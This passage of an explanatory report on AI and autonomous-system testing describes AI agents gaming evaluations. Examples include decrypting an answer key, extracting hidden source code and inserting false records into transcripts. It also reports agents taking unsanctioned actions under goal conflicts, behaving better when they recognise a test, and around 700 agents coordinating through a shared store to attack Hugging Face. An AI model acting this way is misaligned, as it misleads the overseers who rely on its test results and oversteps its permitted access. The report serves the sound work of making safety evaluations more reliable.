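For example, if the improvements were 60, 50 and 100 units, the share would be 110/200, or 55%. Among the 17 language models with enough data, the share averaged slightly over half, with most between 30% and 70%. The share did not clearly rise or fall as models became more capable. Järviniemi and colleagues are unsure how to interpret these figures, with good reason. The share depends on which factors the researchers included and how forcefully they worded them, so a more alarming threat or a weaker instruction could have changed it.

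More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts, especially Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models. But this trend depends heavily on the scenario about buying chips. In that scenario, those models almost always sent the email their user had requested when there was no goal conflict, but often asked him to confirm it first when there was one. The researchers counted this as unsanctioned because he was busy and the decision was urgent, but a careful human assistant might have done the same. When the researchers left out the four environments in which the behaviour was most open to an innocent explanation, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly in the more capable half of the models. Strategic factors also explained a smaller share of the behaviour in those models.

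Some effects depended on the model's developer. Adding irrelevant content increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models and reduced it in Meta's. It made almost no difference to Google's models and had mixed effects on OpenAI's. Testing only one company's models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the others.

Whether the unsanctioned action would succeed had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues treat this as some evidence that the models were not strongly pursuing an outcome, since an agent that was should care a great deal about success. They suggest that the more prominent parts of the story had more influence. But the texts about success were often subtler than those about threats and conflicts, which could run to several paragraphs. Some of the texts about success also hinted at oversight, so the small effect can't be attributed to success alone.

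The models may also have misunderstood what would happen. In one run, Claude Opus 4 dismissed a message asking the chief executive to cancel the wider use of the assistant, and wrote in its reasoning that the message would reach him anyway. But according to the system prompt, he would not see dismissed messages unless he searched for them, which he rarely did. The researchers can't tell whether the model was confused, wrote reasoning that had little to do with its choice, or was misleading anyone who might read that reasoning. Varying the consequences of an action tests how much they affect a model's choice only if the model has understood them.

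### When a factor also makes the test recognisable

A change to the scenario can also affect evaluation awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues used a language model to check some of the transcripts for signs that the agent believed or suspected it was in a test. They did this only for models whose full written reasoning was consistently available. The signs were most common in the Claude 4.5 models, appearing in about 46% of the sampled transcripts for Haiku 4.5 and 30% for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.5, the figure was 2% in one environment and 69% in another. In models from other developers, the few apparent signs were mistaken or ambiguous.

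The researchers then used the same regression to find which factors made the Claude 4.5 models more likely to mention a test. The strategic factors mostly had effects in the expected direction. A goal conflict, for example, made a mention more likely, which makes sense if conflicts are more common in tests than in ordinary work. Goal conflicts and threats had surprisingly small effects, changing the odds by a factor of two at most, even though the scenarios discussed them at length. Oversight and the chance of success had effects of about the same size, which was also surprising because they had little effect on unsanctioned behaviour. The results for irrelevant content and the privacy of reasoning were harder to explain.

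A goal conflict may therefore give the agent a reason to act against its users, and it may also make the agent suspect a test. If suspicion makes the agent behave better, the measured effect of the conflict will be smaller than it would be in real use. The researchers considered estimating how awareness changed behaviour, but their data did not provide strong evidence either way. Such an estimate would also have been hard to interpret, because the researchers did not set the models' awareness, which was partly a response to the conditions, like the drone's speed in fog.

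An agent's awareness that it is being tested can distort the count of unsanctioned behaviour. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 recognised that an alert was part of a test and refused to take part. The run counted as unsanctioned because the agent had not passed the alert on to a human, even though it wrote in its reasoning that suppressing a real alert would be wrong.

### What an additive model can miss

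The regression assumes that each factor multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever the others are, so it can't represent interactions like the drone's problem with low sun and degraded satellite positioning. If a threat mattered only when nobody was watching, for example, the regression would spread that effect over all the runs and give a modest estimate for each factor.

In an exploratory check, Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the chance of success mattered more when the agent had a goal, had no oversight, or was given particular instructions on how to reason. They found no significant interaction in these three of the 66 possible pairs of factors. They did not test more pairs because estimates of interactions are less certain, and because they expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects and to average out across models and environments. These are reasonable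 grounds for stopping, but an interaction that averages out across 11 environments could still be the main trigger in one of them.

In another check, they ran a random selection of combinations 30 times each for a few pairs of model and environment, to estimate how much of the difference between runs was due to the conditions and how much was chance. On average, a regression that included the 12 factors and details specific to each scenario explained about half of the part due to conditions. The regression with only the 12 factors often explained much less. The unexplained part could come from interactions or from details left out of the regressions. In one environment, the random choice of files that the agent had to review made a large difference.

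### Changing one condition around a baseline

A smaller experiment shows why the baseline matters. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that break rules to finish a task or keep themselves running. Their 16 scenarios covered finance, healthcare, programming and computer security. In one, a medical agent has to choose between physical therapy, which the guidelines recommend, and surgery, which earns the hospital more. The agent has three acceptable tools and three harmful ones, and a second language model simulates the results of its actions. A run counts as misaligned if it ends with the agent taking the harmful final action. Across ten models, the share of misaligned runs ranged from 22% to 98%.

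Wang and colleagues then varied five conditions one at a time with a single model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. The conditions were the stakes, the strictness of the feedback when the agent tried a harmful tool, how explicit its goal was, the ethical framework in its instructions, and who would be responsible for the consequences. They did this from two baselines. The main experiment started with medium feedback, which gave the agent strong warnings but left the harmful tools working, while an earlier experiment started with high feedback, which blocked those tools. The table gives the percentage of misaligned runs.

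| Change from the baseline | Medium-feedback baseline | High-feedback baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 79.7 |
| Low stakes instead of high | 88.2 | 68.4 |
| Goal implied instead of explicit | 44.2 | 61.7 |
| Utilitarian instructions | 98.7 | 56.8 |
| Rule-based instructions | 65.6 | 71.9 |
| Virtue-based instructions | 92.9 | 69.9 |
| Agent responsible | 57.6 | 62.8 |
| User responsible | 76.9 | 88.2 |

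Three of the changes had opposite effects in the two experiments. For example, the utilitarian instructions, which told the agent to maximise overall welfare, raised the odds of misalignment about 32-fold in one experiment and cut them to about a third in the other. An additive regression that gave the two experiments equal weight would estimate a roughly threefold increase, which matches neither result. Wang and colleagues suggest an interaction, in which an agent that weighs costs and benefits decides to comply when the system blocks harmful tools and to break the rules when the system only gives warnings.

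Feedback may not be what reversed the effects, because the rates differed between the two experiments even when the five listed conditions were the same. With high feedback and everything else at baseline, the rate was 79.7% in the earlier experiment and 64.1% in the later one. With medium feedback, the rates were 90.8% and 70.3%. The same model had a rate of 86.4% in the comparison of ten models, which also used the medium-feedback baseline. Either something other than the five listed conditions changed, or the rates vary widely from one set of runs to the next. The effects that went in the same direction both times, such as those of implying the goal or making the agent responsible, are better supported.

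Even those changes altered more than one variable. The text that made the agent responsible also included a warning that it might face an audit or termination, which added oversight and a threat. The explicit goal included an instruction to put the agent's sponsor first even if that meant bypassing restrictions, so Summerfield and colleagues' objection about instruction-following applies to much of the baseline rate. The "virtues" in the ethical instructions were loyalty, reliability and obedience, which might encourage an agent to break rules for its employer. The text about stakes went to the program that wrote the scenarios, so lowering the stakes could also have changed the story.

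A small factorial test could show whether changing the strictness of the feedback reverses the effect of the utilitarian instructions. Researchers would write the scenarios once and run each with and without the utilitarian text, under both medium and high feedback, in random order. They would then repeat all four conditions with new scenarios to check that the result did not depend on the first set.

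## When the system recognises the test, exploits the scoring or contacts other runs

A test result is useful only if it depends on the property the team wants to measure. Even when the team has set every condition as planned, an agent can make the result depend on something else by recognising the test and behaving differently, by getting a passing score without doing the task, or by exchanging information with runs that the team treats as separate.

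### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers can count how often a model mentions a test in its reasoning or answers, ask it whether a transcript comes from a test, or look for signs of recognition in its internal activity. Counting mentions is the easiest method, but it misses a model that recognises a test without mentioning it.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave several models simulated work as a research assistant at an AI company. When the models could reason before acting, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1% of cases, compared with 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Opus was slightly better than Sonnet at distinguishing test transcripts from real ones when asked, so its fewer mentions didn't mean it was less able to recognise a test.

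In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) treat how often a model mentions being tested unprompted as a lower bound on its awareness, and how often it recognises a test when asked as probably closer to an upper bound. To measure the second, they show a model one test transcript and one real one and ask which is more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would choose the test transcript about half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 chose it about 1% of the time, although it hardly ever mentioned being tested during the tests. It may not have been checking for signs of a test until it was asked.

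In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked inside six openly available models. They used 16 pairs of prompts that set the same task but presented it either as real use or as an evaluation. At each layer of a model, its internal activity is a list of numbers, *a*. The researchers calculated the average difference within the pairs, *v*, and used it to score new prompts:

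*v* = average of (*a* for the real-use prompt − *a* for the evaluation prompt)

score = (*a* · *v*) / |*v*|

A higher score means the activity looks more like the model's response to real use. At each model's best layer, a random real conversation scored higher than a random test question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the score was little or no better than a random direction at predicting which prompts would lead to a mention. The models may have registered a difference without mentioning it. But the test questions differed from the real conversations in topic, style and length, which could have affected the scores.

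Even the count of mentions depends on how researchers score the answers. Heidari and colleagues first had their judge score answers from 0 to 3 and choose the lower category when in doubt. On that scale, about 3% to 6% of answers from the fully or partly trained Olmo 3 models scored above zero. When the researchers had the same answers rescored from 0 to 100, 57% to 67% scored above zero. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compares six kinds of measurement and finds that they barely correlate, so a claim about awareness has to specify the measure used.

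Unstated awareness can make an agent look much safer than it is. Suppose the invented email agent deletes the complaint in 10% of the runs it thinks are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 80 of 100 test runs, the testers see two deletions. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real use, it will delete 9.5% of real complaints. The testers can't solve this by leaving out the runs in which it mentions a test. If it mentions its suspicion in half of those 80 runs, discarding them still leaves only two deletions in 60 runs, a rate of 3.3%.

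*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to leave a marker in its output when it infers that it is in a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. Researchers can use such a model to check whether their methods detect silent recognition of a test, but not to estimate how common silent recognition is in ordinary models.

### Whether awareness changes behaviour

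To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, researchers have to change that awareness while keeping the rest of the test the same. One way is to edit the model's reasoning, as OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, did in a study published in September 2025. The study examined training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. According to Heidari and colleagues, reasoning about a test made covert actions less common. Some of the training's apparent benefit may therefore have come from models recognising the tests, and might not carry over to real use. Mentions of tests also became much more common after reinforcement learning unrelated to covert actions, so a developer could increase awareness unintentionally.

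Later experiments have given conflicting results on how much awareness of being tested matters. In 2026 work cited by Heidari and colleagues, Aranguri and Bloom found that stated awareness made the open model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests in FORTRESS, a set of prompts about risks to national security and public safety. But Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, also in 2026, put statements about tests into the reasoning of open models and found only small effects on their answers to benchmark questions.

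What the model thinks the test is for may explain some of this disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examines Qwen3-32B's reasoning on FORTRESS. When the model thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. A single figure for awareness would combine these opposite cases. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the July 2026 incident described below, awareness made behaviour worse. GLM 5.2 concluded that its abilities were being tested, which encouraged it to try methods outside the task's limits.

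Researchers can also change a model's awareness of being tested by steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it runs. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Sonnet 4.5, in which steering the model away from patterns linked to fake or suspicious content made it mention tests less often and misbehave more often. This is consistent with the model having behaved better because it was suspicious.

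But steering can also affect behaviour directly. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that models refused fewer requests when researchers suppressed neurons involved in mentioning tests. A further change partly restored the refusals while mentions of tests stayed rare. This suggests that the neurons contributed to both behaviours, and that some of the lost refusals had little to do with awareness.

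Together, these experiments are good evidence that awareness can distort a safety test. Testers can't derive a general correction from them, because the size and direction of the effect vary with the model and the kind of test. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests too often for the results to be reliable.

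### Whether simple tests are easier to recognise

Incremental testing could make it easier for an agent to recognise a test, because it begins with simple cases. A simple test might contain five tidy emails, one of which gives the agent an obvious chance to misbehave, while a real inbox contains unfinished conversations, mistakes and unrelated messages. If agents recognise the early tests most easily, they may behave best in the tests the team uses to decide whether to give them more freedom.

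The evidence supports part of this argument. Souly and colleagues collected real coding tasks that AISI staff had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They summarised the tasks and had models carry them out in a close imitation of Claude Code's environment. When they asked models to pick out the simulated session from a pair, the best model was right only 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. But the models recognised scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage safety research as tests, even though these used the same imitation. The unusual task probably gave these tests away. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* similarly attributes awareness to how plausible the task is, rather than how realistic the scenario is.

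An unusual task is less of a problem in a test if the agent will face the same task in real use, because it should raise the same suspicion there. Souly and colleagues make this argument but point out that companies probably don't yet use models for many of the high-stakes tasks in such tests.

Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to automate making tests more realistic. An auditor model plays the user and supplies the results of the tested model's actions. For each turn, the auditor writes several possible messages, a copy of the tested model criticises them, and the auditor revises them. The copy then chooses the one that looks most like real use. Sonnet 4.6 chose the resulting test transcript as more realistic 26% of the time, up from 10%, and GPT-5.5 did so 6% of the time, up from 1%. The revised tests were longer and more gradual, and made the chance to misbehave less obvious. This fits the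 idea that clean, blunt tests are easier to recognise. Giving the auditor nearly eight times as many turns without the criticism helped much less.

The revision also changed what the tests measured, because the new messages often drifted from the behaviour the testers meant to examine. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less, partly because the original tests had provoked drastic actions, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic ones did not. Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved more, because it went along with harmful requests when they arrived as part of routine work. A team comparing the two versions can't tell how much of the difference comes from the system recognising the test and how much from the new events.

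The invented email agent's testers could use a small factorial design to learn whether the agent recognises a test because the inbox is too simple or because the scenario is implausible. They would write four inboxes, combining either five or 40 emails with a complaint about either the agent or a late delivery, and measure recognition in each. If recognition rises mainly with the complaint about the agent, adding more emails will do little to hide the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also recommends rewriting test prompts in the style of real use, varying their format and including control changes that should have no effect.

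Testers can instead begin with a real session and simulate only what follows. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) does this and has a judge model compare the result with 30 other real sessions. Ten of those sessions contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't mark a session as a test. If the continued session looks less realistic than the original, the simulated part has probably added a clue. This check can still miss clues that the agent notices but the judge doesn't.

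Reviewing transcripts can also mislead if the test allows retries. In Souly and colleagues' tests, when the agent mentioned a test, the auditor could return to an earlier point and try a different approach. Counting only the final attempt would have missed the earlier mentions, so the researchers recorded whether the agent mentioned a test in the final attempt, whether it did so in any attempt, and the average over all attempts.

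### Three scores for one model

Recognising a test can help an agent cheat on it. Heidari and colleagues describe Claude Opus 4.6's behaviour on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions. On two of the 1,266 problems, after ordinary searches had failed, it worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. It made 16 other attempts. But an agent doesn't need to recognise a test to exploit its scoring. If the invented drone's score counts sharp photographs without checking what they show, a learned planner could get full marks by photographing the nearest tank twelve times.

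In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, couldn't measure it reliably (METR, 2026). METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person, and it was trying to estimate the length at which the model completes half its tasks, called the 50% time horizon. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

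METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR counts those runs:

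| Cheating runs count as | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Success within the rules, given how often the model cheats |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Success in the runs without detected cheating |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Ability to get a passing score by any means |

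An agent's honest ability is hard to estimate when it cheats in some runs, however the team counts them. Suppose an agent attempts one long task 20 times. It succeeds honestly in six runs, fails honestly in four and cheats in ten. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 60% if the team leaves those runs out. If the agent couldn't cheat, its rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, depending on how many of the ten runs it would have completed honestly. The 60% figure assumes that it would have succeeded equally often in those runs, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

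METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider even the resulting 11.3-hour figure robust. That figure depends on detecting the cheating. In the invented example, missing two of the ten cheating runs would raise the success rate from 30% to 40%. The 71-hour figure leaves out the cheating runs, which removed all the data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time work. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different result with clearer instructions.

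METR therefore relied on other evidence, namely benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A team that fixes its scoring rule in advance can't choose the most convenient result afterwards. It should write down what counts as cheating, with examples, and report the number of cheating runs along with the result under each scoring rule. It can also test the scoring before using it, by running scripts that submit an empty answer or use a known shortcut. These should fail, but they only check for shortcuts that somebody has thought of. If the team later closes a loophole, it has to rerun every model it wants to compare, because the old and new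 scores come from different tests.

METR says that it might become more worried if it detected much less misbehaviour in future models, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### When separate runs share information

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent tries to exploit a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, but they shared an internal store of software packages, and some found that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

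The agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym's scoring worked. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, so many agents had a reason to look for another way. The agents had already found how to produce the correct answers, but they expected a program to read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such program. This mistaken expectation was enough to influence what hundreds of agents did.

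Testers repeat a task to get several independent samples of an agent's behaviour. In this incident, a later agent received the notes of an earlier agent with the same task and took over its research, so the later result was partly a continuation of the earlier run. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so some runs may have failed because their agents were helping others.

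Of the 1,200 agents, 700 joined the attack, but they influenced one another, so 58% is also not the chance that a single agent would join such an attack. METR identified 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined it. Hundreds changed their plans after one agent posted a discovery and another confirmed it, and many of them might never have tried alone.

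Statisticians can estimate how much information is left when results within a group tend to agree. If *n* runs form groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs in the same group, then:

effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

In a hypothetical test, 1,200 agents can all communicate, half of them succeed, and ρ is 0.1. The effective number of runs is about 10, so the 95% margin of error is about 31 percentage points, compared with about 3 for 1,200 independent runs. Adding more agents to the same group hardly reduces the margin. If the team divides the 1,200 agents into 24 groups of 50 with no contact between groups, the effective number of runs rises to about 203 and the margin falls to about 7 points. Having several groups also lets the team estimate ρ, which it can't do with only one.

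The formula corrects the margin of error but not the success rate. Runs in which agents helped or hindered each other don't measure how an agent performs alone, however many groups there are.

### Checking isolation and the record

Before a large test, a team can use two scripted runs to check that runs are isolated from each other. The first leaves a unique marker in every service it can reach, and the second searches for the marker. Giving each run, or at least each small group of runs, its own copy of those services removes many possible connections between runs. During the test, the team can watch for unexpected traffic, and afterwards search the transcripts for names or phrases that came from another run.

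The scripted check covers only the connections the team knows about. OpenAI's agents also communicated in other parts of the software store and through outside services, much as AISI's agents reused accounts that earlier runs had left online. Clearing a shared service between tests isn't enough either. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of the software store caused an outage. OpenAI investigated and switched to a new copy on 6 July, which erased the messages. By 8 July, agents in a new set of runs were leaving messages again.

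Transcript review is another way to detect contact, but METR's investigation shows how difficult it can be. METR had six days at OpenAI's premises to study about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also controlled about 5% of the agents involved, to do much of the reading. The AI reviewers made mistakes, such as overlooking a large amount of data, and often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR says it couldn't have completed the work in time without the AI reviewers.

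The agents had also inserted false records of actions or their results into about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples that METR found were obvious, small-scale tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler changes. A team can guard against this by recording an agent's actions on a system that the agent can't reach and comparing that record with the transcript.

METR also checked whether it had the right transcripts by taking a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looking for the action that produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. Other teams could use the same method to check whether runs are missing from their records, but it wouldn't tell them whether the transcripts they have are accurate.

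## Deciding whether the evidence supports the next step

Once the team has a reliable record of separate runs, it must decide whether the drone may move on to the next step. As with the scoring rule, the team should set the criterion for that decision before the runs.

### Writing the criterion

A complete criterion states what counts as a failure, what failure rate the team will tolerate, how much confidence it requires, and what sends the campaign back a step. For the move from foam obstacles to the industrial site, the drone's team might write the following. (All the drone's figures in this section are invented.)

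| Part of the criterion | The team's rule |
|---|---|
| Failure | The drone touches an obstacle, crosses the geofence, or has to be stopped by the monitor or a person |
| Tolerated rate | Less than 5% of missions |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Going back | Sensor fault: correct the simulated sensor and return to simulation. Planner fault: return to the planner's own tests. No known cause: stop flying |

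The tolerated rate depends on how much harm the next step could do. A 5% rate would be far too high for a site full of workers, but the next step happens while work is stopped.

What counts as a failure can be as contentious as the failure rate. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, a summary on a website that tracks vehicle rules, describes a dispute over which incidents manufacturers of automated driving systems must report. The draft UN rules gave "collision" as an example of a failure to meet the requirements. One proposal was to delete the example, on the grounds that other road users cause some collisions and no system could avoid some others. Counting every collision is simpler, but a car hit from behind at a red light would then count as having failed. A team that wants to exclude such cases should decide in advance who will judge them and by what rule.

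A run also has to be demanding enough to count as a success. Li and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a green traffic light. The car passes at the same speed whether it is obeying the light or ignoring it. Similarly, a drone mission with no obstacles near the route does not show whether the drone can avoid them. The team can count only missions in which the drone had to steer around something, and apply the 5% limit to those.

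### How many runs without a failure

If a system fails in a proportion *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 95% confidence, the team chooses *n* so that a system that is only just unacceptable would get through without a failure 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a tolerated rate of 5%, this gives 58.4, so the team needs 59 runs.

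| Tolerated failure rate | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small failure rates, *n* is close to 3/*p*, so ruling out a rate one-tenth as high takes about ten times as many runs. Even if all 30 flights with foam obstacles in the drone's original plan had succeeded, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

The 95% describes how reliably the test catches a drone that isn't good enough. A drone that fails in 5% of missions would complete 59 without a failure slightly less than one time in 20. This doesn't mean a drone that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the drone was to be good enough before the test.

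Requiring no failures at all also turns away many good systems. The team can allow one or two failures if it makes more runs. Each rule in this table gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

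The team has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans 299 runs, sees one failure and then extends the test to 473. A drone with a true failure rate of 1% then has two chances to pass, and will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

### When the runs resemble each other

These numbers assume that the runs are independent and that their conditions are typical of those the drone will meet. Suppose the team makes 300 flights without a failure, ten on each of 30 mornings. Flights on the same morning share the sun, the wind and the positions of the equipment, so their results tend to agree. If the correlation within a morning is 0.3, the formula used earlier for agents that share information gives:

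300 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3) = 300 / 3.7 ≈ 81

The 300 flights provide about as much evidence as 81 independent ones. They show that the failure rate is below about 3.6%, whereas 300 independent flights would have shown it to be below 1%. To show a rate below 1%, the team would need more than 1,100 flights in groups of ten, or a single flight on each of 299 mornings. Two flights each morning would be a reasonable compromise, requiring about 390 flights over 195 mornings.

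The team can't estimate the correlation from these results, because every flight ended the same way. It can use a measurement that varies, such as how close the drone came to a pipe, as a rough guide. It can also repeat the calculation with less favourable values. At a correlation of 0.6, for example, the 300 flights provide only as much evidence as 47 independent flights.

### The estimate of 11 billion miles

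The same arithmetic makes it very hard to demonstrate a road vehicle's safety through road testing alone. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far a fleet of automated vehicles would have to drive to show that its death rate was below the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, if it was in fact 20% lower. The fleet would need to drive 11 billion miles for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. This would take a hundred cars about 500 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

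A standard approximation reproduces the figure. If λ₀ is the human death rate per mile and λ is the vehicles' rate, then:

miles = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ))²

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. With a λ of 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, the result is about 11.3 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would be involved in about 124 deaths and the automated vehicles in about 99. Over far fewer miles, a 20% difference could easily be due to chance.

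The mileage needed depends strongly on what the developer wants to show. To show only that the vehicles are no worse than human drivers, 275 million miles without a death would be enough. If the vehicles had half the human death rate, the formula would give about 1.1 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a 20% reduction in injuries would take about 161 million miles to demonstrate. However, fewer injuries don't necessarily mean fewer deaths.

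All these figures are based only on evidence from the road, and on the assumptions that each mile is independent, the human death rate is fixed, and the software never changes. A company that updates its software every month could never finish such a test on one version.

Simulation reduces the burden by letting the team test rare, dangerous conditions directly. Suppose the drone meets low sun and degraded satellite positioning together in one mission in 1,000. The team would need about 299,000 ordinary missions to see that combination 299 times, but it can set up the same combination 299 times in a simulator. If these runs show that the failure rate under the combination is below 1%, the combination causes fewer than one failure per 100,000 missions. That conclusion depends on knowing accurately how often the combination occurs, and the method covers only conditions that somebody thought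 to simulate.

Build-up helps with conditions nobody thought of. The drone first encounters them a few at a time, at low speed and away from people, and testers add each one to the simulator. But neither method measures a death rate as 11 billion miles of driving would. Together they replace that measurement with an argument that requires far less driving but more assumptions.

### What makes simulated evidence count

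About 30,000 simulated missions without a failure are enough to show that the drone's failure rate in the simulator is below 0.01%. If the team then checks the simulator against 59 real flights and it predicts every result correctly, they have shown only that the simulator misses a real failure in fewer than 5% of missions, and another million simulated missions would not lower that 5% limit.

The team can learn more from each real flight by comparing predicted and measured distances instead of passes and failures. If the simulator always predicts the drone's closest approach to a pipe to within 0.3 metres, a simulated mission in which the drone stays a metre away has a comfortable margin, while one in which it passes at 0.2 metres has none, even though both count as successes.

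For the simulated results to support a claim about real flights, several things have to be true:

- The simulator has to include whatever could cause the failure, such as thin pipes that the laser misses.
- The real flights used for checking must not be the ones the team used to adjust the simulator, and they have to span the conditions in the claim. Agreement under an overcast sky is weak evidence about low sun.
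- The simulated drone has to run the same software, with the same settings, as the real one.
- The mixture of conditions has to match real use, or the team has to weight the results to correct for the difference.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, treats simulation as a complement to live data. The simulation must first go through verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that engineers built the simulation as they intended, validation checks that it matches reality, and accreditation is official acceptance for a particular use. Testers must also record which hardware and software versions the simulation used.

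There is less agreement on how large an error should be acceptable. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* reports on a May 2026 workshop about using simulation more widely in UN vehicle rules. The participants still had to agree on how to treat uncertainty, what safety margins to require and how to grade a simulator's credibility.

### Which results survive a change

An earlier result remains good evidence if nothing it depended on has changed. The team can use its map of the drone to work this out:

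| Change | Results that usually survive | Results the team needs again |
|---|---|---|
| Repair to the isolated program that sorts photographs | All flight results | Photograph tests and a check of processor timing |
| New rule in a programmed planner | Separate tests of the sensors, position software and flight controller | Planner tests and affected missions |
| Retraining of a learned planner | The same separate tests | All planner tests and complete missions |
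| New industrial site | Stopping distance and software delays | Sensor and position tests, the frequency of each condition, and the simulator's comparison with real flights |

Even the surviving results have limits, since a new planner may ask for tighter turns than the flight controller's tests covered.

Retraining is a bigger change than it may appear, because it can alter parameters throughout a neural network. Adding examples of wet tanks to the training data could change how the drone flies around dry ones. The Department of Defense also points out that repeated training on the same inputs can produce different models. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer can affect its behaviour too, so the manual tells testers to consider this when moving a model between platforms. Replacing the model underlying a language-model agent is at least as large a change as retraining.

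A road vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its automated system is designed to work. In comments on a draft of the UN regulation described below, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an American industry group, asked for guidance that would let manufacturers make small adjustments to this domain without full recertification. That is reasonable for a few more streets like those already tested, but an extension that looks small on a map can include a tramline or steep hill when the car has never been tested on one. Recording the new area's conditions with a human driver, and comparing them with those already tested, would help show whether the extension introduces new conditions.

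### Choosing regression tests

A regression test repeats an earlier test to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. Engineers often repeat the tests most closely related to the code they changed. This works badly for a planner, because one new rule can affect its choices in almost any situation. On the X-62A, where some software changes took less than a day, repeating every test after each change would hardly have been practical.

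Suppose the drone's planner is programmed and always gives the same output for the same input. After adding a rule that keeps the drone farther from thin pipes, the team could choose its tests as follows:

1. It replays the recorded inputs from 20,000 simulated missions through the new planner. In 18,600 missions, the new planner makes exactly the same choice at every moment. If nothing else has changed, those missions would go as they did before.
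2. It reruns the other 1,400 missions in a closed-loop simulation, since a replay can't show how they would now end.
3. It adds every mission that exposed a fault in an earlier version.
4. It reruns 299 of the 18,600 unchanged missions, chosen at random. A different result in any of them would mean that the replay had missed something, such as a change in timing.
5. It chooses real flights from the missions whose results changed most, with a few random ones.

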